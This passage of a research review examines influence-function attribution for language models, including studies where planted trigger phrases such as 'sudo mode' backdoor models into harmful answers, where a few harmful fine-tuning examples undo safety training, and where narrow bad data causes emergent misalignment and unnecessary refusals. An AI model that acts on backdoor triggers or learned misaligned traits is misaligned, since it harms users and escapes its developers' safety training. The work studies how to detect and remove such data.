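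*Under the Influence* objects that high-scoring documents may share something with the question other than its procedure. The correlations are open to this objection because an influence score covers the whole written answer, not just the numbers. Two slope questions whose answers differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair used the same formula and had the same result, but one answer had fewer line breaks, and the correlation was 0.55. Two unrelated facts, the symbol for gold and the name for a housefly's larva, had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both answers were short and put the key word in quotation marks.

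The control questions were meant to rule this out, and the slope controls had a correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions. But the controls resembled the real questions in appearance, while their answers lacked the long run of steps and formulas that the real answers shared. A stricter control would keep the procedure and change the wording of the answer.

The evidence from code has a similar weakness. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were more than ten times as common at the top of the reasoning lists as in the training data. They were about as common at the bottom, among documents that make the answer less likely, and were also over-represented for the control questions that need no reasoning. Their style or subject may explain this pattern as well as any procedure they teach does.

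Ruis and colleagues also found that, relative to how much information the answer contained, documents had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones. They take this as a sign that the model draws on a broader set of documents when it reasons. But documents also had higher and more variable influence on the control questions, whose answers are in the prompt, than on the reasoning questions. High influence on this measure therefore does not reliably show that a model is recalling a document.

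A more general worry is that the two models' scores barely agree. On the 36 questions that both models received, the scores for the same question had an average correlation of 0.02 (0.03 for slope questions), although both models had trained on the same data. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the larger model relies on different documents, but most of each ranking may equally be noise or reflect peculiarities of one model. The tops of the rankings agree better, since at least six of the 20 slope explanations that the researchers identified ranked in the top 100 for both models. But the top is not always reliable either, as the most influential document for one slope question in the larger model was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946.

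Ruis and colleagues also did not retrain a model without the documents that explain slopes, but they did test EK-FAC by removing fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples for a reading-comprehension task, then removed 2,000 and repeated the fine-tuning five times. Accuracy was 57% after removing random examples, 43% after removing those TracIn ranked highest, and 38% after removing those EK-FAC ranked highest. This shows that the scores can identify examples that matter for accuracy, at least when the examples make up a quarter of a small dataset and the model sees them just before the test. It is much harder to do this for a slope explanation that the model sees somewhere in the middle of pretraining. Ruis and colleagues say that the same experiment on even a subset of the pretraining data would take an extreme amount of compute for a model of this size.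 *Under the Influence* makes such an experiment feasible by training much smaller models on filtered corpora.

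## A controlled test: removing a fact or a grammar pattern and retraining

*Under the Influence* deletes every sentence with a chosen property from a training corpus, retrains the model to check that its ability depended on those sentences, and then tests whether influence scores identify them.

### Splitting the corpus and training two models

The property is either a grammar pattern or a fact. The researchers train a full model on the whole corpus and a filtered model on what remains after the deletion. Both use the GPT-2 architecture, with 125 million parameters for corpora of up to 1.3 billion tokens and 356 million for larger ones. The corpora contain 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. For facts, they also use 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

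They studied four grammar patterns, each tested with pairs of sentences that differ in one point:

- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "herself".
- Negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- Existential "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Wh-islands, where a question word must stay next to its noun: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

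A model passes a grammar item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. The facts come from a benchmark of relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact, the model has to rank the right answer above about 30 alternatives, in three different phrasings. The test includes only facts whose two names occur together in at least ten sentences of the corpus.

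The table gives the results for the largest Common Corpus model and the Wikipedia model.

| Property | Full model correct | Filtered model correct | Queries only the full model got right | Queries only the filtered model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 | 103 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 | 1 |
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 | 1 |
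| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 | 49 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 601 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 of 3,221 | 158 |

On three of the four patterns, the filtered model scores at or barely above chance. It does better on existential "there", perhaps because the filter missed some sentences with that pattern. In a hand-checked sample, the filter caught 78% of them. The model may also have learned the pattern from related sentences. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes models that judged a construction well without ever seeing it in training, and attributes this to such indirect evidence.

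Facts are harder to remove. The researchers deleted every sentence that names both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also deleted sentences that name only one part if that name has fewer than 30,000 mentions. The model trained on the filtered Wikipedia still correctly answered 398 of the 659 facts (60%) that the full model got right.

The last column of the table also suggests that filtering may not explain all 261 facts that only the full Wikipedia model got right. The filtered model learned 158 facts that the full model did not. The researchers attribute these gains to the removal of tempting wrong answers, such as Warsaw for questions about other capitals. But the two models also saw their training data in different orders, and the researchers trained only one of each. If two runs on identical data would each learn about 158 facts that the other missed, only about 100 of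 the 261 losses would be due to the filtering. This is a rough estimate, since filtering probably caused some of the gains, but an influence method could fail on many of these queries even if it were accurate.

### The influence contrast

The researchers then scored training sentences for the queries that only the full model got right. A sentence can be influential for "The boy hurt himself" because it is about boys or about injuries, neither of which has anything to do with reflexives. To cancel such effects, the researchers subtract the sentence's influence on the wrong version:

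$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,\text{correct})-I(z,\text{incorrect})$$

Suppose "The boy hurt the dog" scores 0.30 for the correct sentence and 0.29 for the incorrect one, while "The king blamed himself" scores 0.20 and 0.05. Ranking by the score for the correct sentence alone puts "The boy hurt the dog" first. Ranking by contrast, the difference between the two scores, puts "The king blamed himself" first, with 0.15 against 0.01.

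The contrast requires a wrong sentence that differs from the correct one in exactly the right place, and someone who knows which is correct. A user who asks why a model wrote a particular paragraph has only the paragraph, so the researchers repeated the ranking with the correct sentence alone. The results were similar for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items. For those two patterns, the results below, which use the contrast, are better than most users could get.

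### How many of the top ten have the property

The researchers compared K-FAC, which uses a factored approximation of the curvature; TrackStar, which was built for searching a whole corpus; and GradSim, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature. All three used compressed gradients scaled to unit length. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the deleted property, on average, for the 5.6-billion-token model.

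| Pattern | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Wh-islands | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexives | 12% | 20% | 30% |

For facts, TrackStar did best, with 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. K-FAC was close behind, which makes it the most consistent of the three methods. GradSim clearly beat TrackStar on wh-islands, although the paper calls GradSim consistently the weakest.

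BM25, the word-search formula, found reflexives perfectly. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive, so the contrast reduces the search to a word like "himself". The researchers had used the same words to define the property, so no model is necessary to find it. For facts, the contrast makes BM25 worse, because subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only "France", and any sentence about France then scores well. BM25 improved considerably when it searched for the correct sentence alone.

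These percentages also depend on how the researchers decide whether a model knows something. They summed the log-probabilities of all the tokens, which favours shorter sentences, and their tokeniser splits "himself" into two tokens but not the other reflexives. When they averaged per token instead, K-FAC's precision rose from 30% to 46% for reflexives and fell from 51% to 28% for negative polarity items, though the latter result used only eight queries. The ranking of the three methods stayed the same. Requiring a clear margin between the sentences didn't change the main conclusions.

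The results for facts are probably better than a search of the whole Wikipedia corpus would give. The researchers scored a sample of 5 million of its 196 million sentences, but added every sentence about the fact in question. A full search would include about 39 times as many irrelevant sentences that could take one of the same ten places. For grammar, the sample kept the original proportions.

Two further comparisons concern methods used for large language models. EK-FAC, which corrects K-FAC's curvature values, had an average precision of 56.1% over the four patterns, against 55.9% for K-FAC in the same setting. The correction made no practical difference here, although it mattered a great deal in Hong and colleagues' small networks. The researchers also tried query batching, Anthropic's way of compressing the queries instead of the training gradients. In a check of just 16 queries per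 pattern, its scores had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those of the other K-FAC and EK-FAC versions, although its precision was at most 6 percentage points below the best.

### Related evidence or noise?

A top-ranked sentence without the property may be an error, or it may have helped the model in another way. The researchers examined such sentences in K-FAC's rankings and judged most of those for grammar to be indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" also links a boy to a masculine pronoun, and a sentence with a negation but no "anymore" could support part of the polarity pattern. This is plausible, but negations and possessive pronouns are common in any text, so a comparison with random sentences is needed.

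For facts, the researchers sorted the Wikipedia model's top ten sentences by content. About 66% name only one of the two entities in the fact, and 19% name both. Counting the 66% as misses is a little harsh, because the researchers had deleted single mentions of rarer names, reasoning that these might help teach the fact. Mentions of a name can make it a more likely answer in general, which helps when the model has to choose from a list.

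Other evidence also suggests that joint mentions only partly explain which facts a model learns. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) propose a method for testing such ideas. They choose questions that a model can answer at some point in its training, find the matching documents in the data it has just seen, edit them, and repeat that stretch of training. Their experiments support a link between joint mentions and learned facts, but they conclude that existing ways of finding the relevant documents do not fully explain what a model knows.

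Another group of misses looks more like a fault of the scoring. About 22% of the top sentences for facts are fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of them mention a correct entity, so this group overlaps with the others. The researchers blame the scaling of gradients to unit length. Suppose a query's gradient is (1, 1, 0), where the numbers stand for the name, the relation and everything else. A long sentence that states the fact among other things has the gradient (2, 2, 4), and a fragment with only the name has (0.5, 0, 0). The sentence ranks first by unscaled dot product, 4 to 0.5, but the fragment ranks first after scaling, 0.71 to 0.58. Scaling keeps long, irrelevant passages off the top of TrackStar's lists, but it can also put a very short text about one thing there.

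### Retraining without the misses

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested directly whether such misses matter. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammar patterns. They computed influence on the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences, which serves the same purpose as subtracting two influence scores. They set aside every sentence that contained the pattern being tested and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.

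For all 15 patterns in all five models, accuracy on new test pairs was lower after retraining without these sentences than after retraining without random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The difference ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Little of it can be chance, because the compared models had the same starting parameters and data order. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other pattern by only 0.3.

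Dai and colleagues also compared influential sentences with random ones, as the grammar argument required. They broke each pattern's filter into its structural conditions and counted how many of them the influential sentences met. Across the 11 patterns where they could measure it, the median was 4.7 times the rate for matched random sentences. Shared vocabulary explained much less. For a pattern with a reflexive and a relative clause, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no relative clause.

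Removing these indirect examples hurt performance more than removing 60,000 sentences that contain the pattern, in the five cases with enough such sentences. But 60,000 is a large group, so the result does not establish that any one sentence in a top ten matters. The largest losses came mostly from patterns that the models had barely learned. On one pattern, the original models were right only 31% of the time, which is below chance, so the removal may have changed a preference for particular test phrasings more than any knowledge of grammar. Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters missed.

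Their experiment took 270 training runs and about 5,700 hours of processor time. *Under the Influence* needed about 1,730 hours but trained each model with a single random seed and used only one architecture. Neither study shows how the proportions change in larger models, where Anthropic's team found more abstract influences.

### How far attribution methods agree

K-FAC and TrackStar returned quite different sentences for wh-islands, although both are meant to estimate influence. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured how much such methods agree. They fine-tuned seven language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 models, they applied 12 attribution methods to 1,000 random documents.

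The methods fall into four families. Four compare gradients, one of them with an inverse Hessian. Three compare the model's internal activations or attention patterns, two use separate embedding models, and three, including BM25, count shared words. Schoenegger and Roth compared every pair of methods in three ways:

- whether the two methods treat the same documents as similar to each other;
- the rank correlation between their scores for all the documents;
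- how well one method's scores predict which of two random documents the other ranks higher.

Methods from the same family tended to treat the same documents as similar, but their rankings agreed only moderately. Between families, agreement was low on all three measures, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Only pairs within a family consistently predicted each other's choices more than 75% of the time. Across families, only pairs of a word-based and an embedding method got above 65%, where chance is 50%. Agreement could be poor even within a family. For example, on general instructions, one gradient method predicted the Hessian-based method's choices 56% of the time. The methods grouped into much the same families across models and tasks.

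The earlier paper *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) also tested whether simple similarity could replace influence functions. With BERT models, some gradient methods that need little compute correlated highly with Hessian-based ones, while similarity and gradient methods agreed only modestly. Schoenegger and Roth found considerably lower correlations overall, but they ranked in the same order.

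They also suggest a reason why methods with nearly unrelated rankings have done about equally well in practical tests. Such methods might disagree about the full ranking and still agree on which of two documents matters more. This argument has a flaw. For a single query, Kendall's $\tau$, one of the rank correlations that they report, is already a count of pairwise agreements. Two methods order a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs in the same way. The predictor that Schoenegger and Roth fit for each query can also learn to reverse a method's order, so its accuracy comes to roughly

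$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.5 or −0.5. If two methods rank the documents identically for one query and in reverse order for the next, their average correlation is 0 and the predictor is right every time. The high predictability and near-zero correlation they report between the plain gradient methods and the Hessian-based one thus mostly reflect reversed orders. A user who wants to know which document helped the model would get opposite answers from the two kinds of method.

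Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on this argument, is to preselect documents for a compute-heavy method with a lighter method from the same family. Anthropic instead preselected documents for EK-FAC with a word filter, which belongs to a different family. Schoenegger and Roth read 60 pairs of document lists and found that BM25 often matched documents because of recurring instructions and templates. The other methods they examined more often grouped documents by the kind of answer given, such as refusals of unsafe requests.

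The level of agreement between methods doesn't show whether they are accurate, or which family is right when they disagree. Schoenegger and Roth chose not to test the scores against retraining, so their study can't show whether the documents that only one family ranks highly are the ones that changed the model.

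## Changing a fine-tuned model by filtering or rewriting influential examples

If attribution scores identify the data responsible for a behaviour, changing those data should change the behaviour. Fine-tuning is a good setting for testing this because the datasets are small enough to retrain on. It also matters to developers in practice, because a few harmful examples in a fine-tuning dataset can undo a model's safety training.

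### Finding twenty harmful examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, used LoRA to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Before fine-tuning, attempts to get a harmful answer from Llama 2 succeeded 0.24% of the time. Fine-tuning on benign examples raised this to 0.48%, while fine-tuning on 230 benign and 20 harmful examples raised it to 90.48%. The 20 harmful examples were therefore responsible as a group, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top when the query is a harmful answer.

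The comparison covered a plain product of gradients, LiSSA, DataInf (a fast approximation to the inverse Hessian), and RepSim, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example was harmful. The last row gives the share of harmful examples in the data, which is the rate expected from picking at random.

| Method | Llama 2, 50% harmful | Llama 2, 25% | Llama 2, 8% | Mistral, 50% harmful | Mistral, 25% | Mistral, 8% |
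|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of gradients | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% | 82.5% | 35.0% | 21.2% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% | 82.5% | 35.0% | 21.2% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% | 92.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| RepSim | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| Random pick | 50% | 25% | 8% | 50% | 25% | 8% |

The gradient methods did well only when half the data were harmful. With 8% harmful data, two of them did far worse than chance on Llama 2, so they systematically scored benign examples higher than harmful ones. For a question about insider trading, LiSSA's top result was an explanation of linear regression.

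RepSim is also less successful than the table suggests, because someone cleaning a dataset needs to find all the harmful examples, not just one. When 8% of the data was harmful, RepSim's top 20 contained on average 51% of the harmful examples for Llama 2 but only 16% for Mistral. The gradient methods found 10% to 14%, and a random choice of 20 would find 8%.

In a second task, the models learned to label emotions, transform sentences or solve arithmetic problems, and a method was correct if it picked a training example from the same category as the query. All the methods scored at least 94% on arithmetic. On the sentence transformations, the gradient methods scored between 14% and 54%, while RepSim scored 100%. In a third task, planted trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" made the models give harmful answers. With five different triggers, RepSim matched the query to an example with the same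 trigger at least 95% of the time, while the gradient methods did so at most 43% of the time.

These two tasks assume that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the query, which favours similarity measures such as RepSim. Koh and Liang found that some photographs of dogs helped a network recognise a fish, but a method that selected those photographs would be marked wrong under this scoring. Li and colleagues partly address this by fine-tuning new models on only the examples each method selected. RepSim's selections produced better models on the emotion and sentence data, while all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic.

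### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues first blame the inverse Hessian. In a very large model, the loss is flat in most directions, and in those directions the damped inverse is $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the damping. They argue that the whole matrix is then close to $I/\lambda$, so multiplying by it hardly changes the ranking of training examples. They estimate the difference between the two matrices as $\lVert H\rVert/\lambda^2$, where $\lVert H\rVert$ is the largest curvature.

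LiSSA and the plain gradient product give nearly identical scores, which fits this explanation, but flat directions alone cannot make the scores match. With the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the training examples' gradients lie entirely in directions with some curvature, so the correction disappears only if that curvature is small compared with the damping. In that case, a different $\lambda$ or a better curvature estimate might fix the problem.

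The second explanation is that it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of the gradient methods was low and varied between checkpoints, while RepSim's was steady.

The distance a model's parameters move during fine-tuning doesn't show how much its behaviour changes. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on benign data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. Distance is therefore a poor measure of influence. The influence formula instead multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the query's loss, so two changes of equal length can have very different predicted effects. If that gradient is (1, 0), a move of (0.13, 0) changes the loss by about 0.13, while a move of (0, 0.13) leaves it nearly unchanged.

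### Scoring a trait instead of an answer

The query may also be the problem, because the gradient of an answer that recommends revenge reflects its legal terms and ordinary phrases as well as its malice. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how a training example would move the model along an internal direction that represents a trait, such as "evil".

The direction is a list of numbers $v$, as long as the list of activations $a$ at one layer of the model. The product $v\cdot a$ measures how strongly the trait is present. If $v=(0.6, 0.8)$ and the activations are (3, 4), it is 5. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of this product:

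$$-\nabla_\theta\bigl(v\cdot a(q,\theta)\bigr)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

With this sign, a positive score predicts that an extra copy of $z$ would strengthen the trait. The method still needs queries, because the gradient depends on the text the model is processing. Kowal and colleagues sample answers from the fine-tuned model, have another language model rate them for the trait, and average the gradients of the five answers with the most extreme ratings. They approximate the inverse with EK-FAC.

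Two shortcuts avoid computing gradients. Projection Difference computes $v\cdot a$ for a training example's answer and subtracts $v\cdot a$ for the answer the model would have given to the same prompt. Vector Filter uses only the training answer's $v\cdot a$. If $v=(0.6, 0.8)$, the training answer has activations (3, 4) and the model's own answer has (3, 3), Projection Difference gives $5-4.2=0.8$, while Vector Filter gives 5. Vector Filter can therefore flag an example that would teach the model little, because the model already answers that way. Kowal and colleagues derive both shortcuts as approximations to Concept Influence, but the derivation sets two large matrices equal to the identity and treats a gradient as proportional to a difference in activations, so it is better as motivation for the shortcuts than as evidence that their scores are similar to Concept Influence's.

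The experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave on unrelated questions. Each training set was half good answers and half bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or wrong solutions to maths problems. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on these sets, ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained. A language model then rated the retrained models for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

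Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting where it had appeared. Training on only the top 10% to 20% often produced a model that showed the trait more strongly than one trained on the whole mixture. With insecure code, Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full mixture and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

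Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets for both traits. The shortcuts did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. On the wrong maths solutions, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A mistake in arithmetic doesn't look evil, so a method that only measures how evil a text looks to the model cannot detect that training on it makes the model more evil.

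| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The last two times don't include preparing the inverse Hessian. At these speeds, Vector Filter would take 16 hours to process a million examples, and Concept Influence would take almost two weeks.

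Kowal and colleagues also grouped training examples by the topics that activate a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into more interpretable features. For the answer recommending revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups also changed the trait more when they were selected using Concept Influence.

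A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Vector Filter gave the best result of the methods compared, although it has the least connection to the effect of training on the data.

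### Text classifiers and harmless look-alikes

A developer who wants to remove toxic examples could also run a text classifier over the dataset, which requires no access to the trained model. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compare this approach with attribution in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that tests attribution methods on practical tasks. For toxicity, they hide fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, they add safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests.

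The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is approximately the average of the precision at each unsafe example's rank. If two unsafe examples rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, for an average of 0.75. A random ranking would score about 0.01 here.

| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a text classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
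| Llama Guard 3, a text classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Activation similarity, 8-billion-parameter Llama | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, 8-billion-parameter Llama | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Activation similarity, 1-billion-parameter Llama | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS, 1-billion-parameter Llama | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC, 1-billion-parameter Llama | 0.609 | 0.334 |

LESS compares gradients after scaling them to unit length. On the larger model, activation similarity was almost perfect without the look-alikes, but with them it fell below the two best classifiers, whose results barely changed. OpenAI's moderation tool, also a classifier, did worse than every attribution method in the table. Classifiers also detect only a fixed kind of content, so the wrong maths solutions that made Qwen misbehave would probably pass a toxicity filter.

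Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that LESS flagged most strongly, retrained the model, and report that it became safer. They didn't retrain with any other attribution method, so the experiment doesn't show whether the differences in the table carry over to retrained models.

Methods that need less computation also do well on the benchmark's other tasks. To fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama on a target task, Jiao and colleagues selected training data by gradient similarity, which took 11 times as much computation as random selection. The resulting models scored 58.4% on MMLU (a general knowledge test), 57.8% on maths problems and 65.5% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Models trained on random selections averaged 60.2%, 59.6% and 65.6%. A weighted form of activation similarity reached 62.4%, 59.6% and 66.9% with 6 times the computation of random selection. Three random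 selections differed by up to 1.5 points on MMLU, so only the larger gaps are meaningful.

On fact tracing, BM25 lost its advantage when names in the supporting sentences were replaced, such as Microsoft with Google. For the 8-billion-parameter model, BM25 found 31% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while gradient similarity and activation similarity each found 63%. The gain over word matching therefore did not depend on gradients.

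### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Deleting examples removes one source of a behaviour, but the model may have others. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, therefore tested several ways of changing the same examples. They studied abstention in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. A model abstains when it declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. All four were trained on the same 64,000 instruction examples in the same order.

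Using EK-FAC, they scored every training example by its estimated effect on the probability of 300 abstaining answers. They took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should discourage it. Each group is 2.5% of the data. They then retrained the models in four ways:

- without the chosen examples;
- with double weight on them;
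- with their answers replaced by a refusal, such as a statement that the model lacks the information;
- with their answers replaced by a statement that the model will comply.

The prompts stayed the same, and randomly chosen examples received the same treatment for comparison.

Deletion and upweighting had weak effects that varied during training and were sometimes the opposite of those expected. Using larger weights or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples did not give a consistent pattern. Rewriting had larger effects in the expected direction, and these effects generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the refusal rewriting.

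| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Choosing which examples to rewrite by influence score improved results by about 2 to 16 percentage points over choosing them at random. Some of the added refusals were mistakes. In the larger OLMo model, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68% when the lowest-scoring examples were rewritten. The gains were concentrated on questions with unknown answers or false premises, which made up most of the queries used for scoring, so the models had not simply learned to refuse everything.

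Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in the larger OLMo model. The table gives the results on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A higher score means a safer model, and the unmodified model scored 84.1%.

| Change to the chosen examples | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Double the weight | 81.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
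| Rewrite as refusals | 85.9% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Rewrite as compliance | 41.6% | 58.4% | 63.1% |

Doubling the weight of the examples with the highest influence scores made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of the lowest-scoring ones made it slightly safer, the opposite of what was expected. Deleting either group gave the same result. Rewriting answers to comply with the requests did far more damage, especially when the highest-scoring examples were rewritten. On another set of harmful requests, though, this lowered the model's score from 79.2% to 33.4% for the highest-scoring examples and to 34.6% for random ones, so choosing examples by influence made almost no difference. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals also lowered the model's score on XSTest, a test for unnecessary refusals, from 51.6% to 25.2%.

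A weak response to deletion does not necessarily mean the influence scores are wrong. As with the duplicated patient in the hospital data, the other 62,400 examples may teach the same behaviour, and the model may have learned much of it in pretraining. But influence scores estimate the effects of deletion and upweighting, and redundancy does not explain why they often got the direction of the effect wrong. Those errors may come from noise, the limits of a local estimate, or both.

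Rewriting tests whether the scores find good places to intervene. It doesn't test the influence estimate, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, because it replaces the example's gradient with a different one. Examples at both ends of the ranking were useful to rewrite, although the scores assign them opposite effects. Many of the selected examples contain a question with no good answer. One of the highest-scoring is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and one of the lowest-scoring has an answer where the model could have admitted ignorance. The scores therefore seem better at finding examples relevant to abstention than at determining what each example contributes.

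Such examples can also be found with less compute by measuring how strongly the model's activations represent a question as unanswerable. Choosing examples this way worked about as well as using influence scores when the new answers were compliant, but much less well when they were refusals. This is probably because many of the chosen examples already contained refusals, which left little to change. In the smallest model, influence scores also gave larger and more lasting effects than TRAK, gradient similarity or choosing the examples with the highest loss. This is one of the better results for influence functions on language models. The smallest model's ranking also worked for the other three models, though not always as well as their own rankings.

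### Useful scores and correct causes

A score can be useful for choosing data without correctly measuring an example's effect on the model. It is useful if acting on it gives a better model than acting on random examples or on those a simpler method chooses. It measures the effect correctly if, without the example, the model would have differed by the predicted amount and in the predicted direction. WildGuard gives a toxic conversation the same score whether or not the model has trained on it, so its score cannot measure what that conversation did to the model, even if it works well for cleaning data. The same is true of Vector Filter, because Kowal and colleagues apply it to the model before fine-tuning.

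This may explain why methods can do equally well in practice while disagreeing about individual examples, as Schoenegger and Roth found that methods from different families often do. If a dataset contains 50 toxic conversations, two methods can both rank those 50 highest but in opposite orders. Removing all 50 gives the same model either way, so retraining doesn't show which conversation mattered most.

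Deleting examples gives better evidence of cause when the behaviour has few other sources. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, a planted trigger almost stopped working after the top-ranked tenth of the data was removed. The base model would not have learned the trigger already, so the removed examples must have contained most of what taught it. Emergent misalignment is similar, because half of each dataset consisted of bad answers. Abstention is different because the models already abstained on a third to a half of the unanswerable questions after ordinary fine-tuning, and no group of 1,600 examples was the only source of that behaviour.
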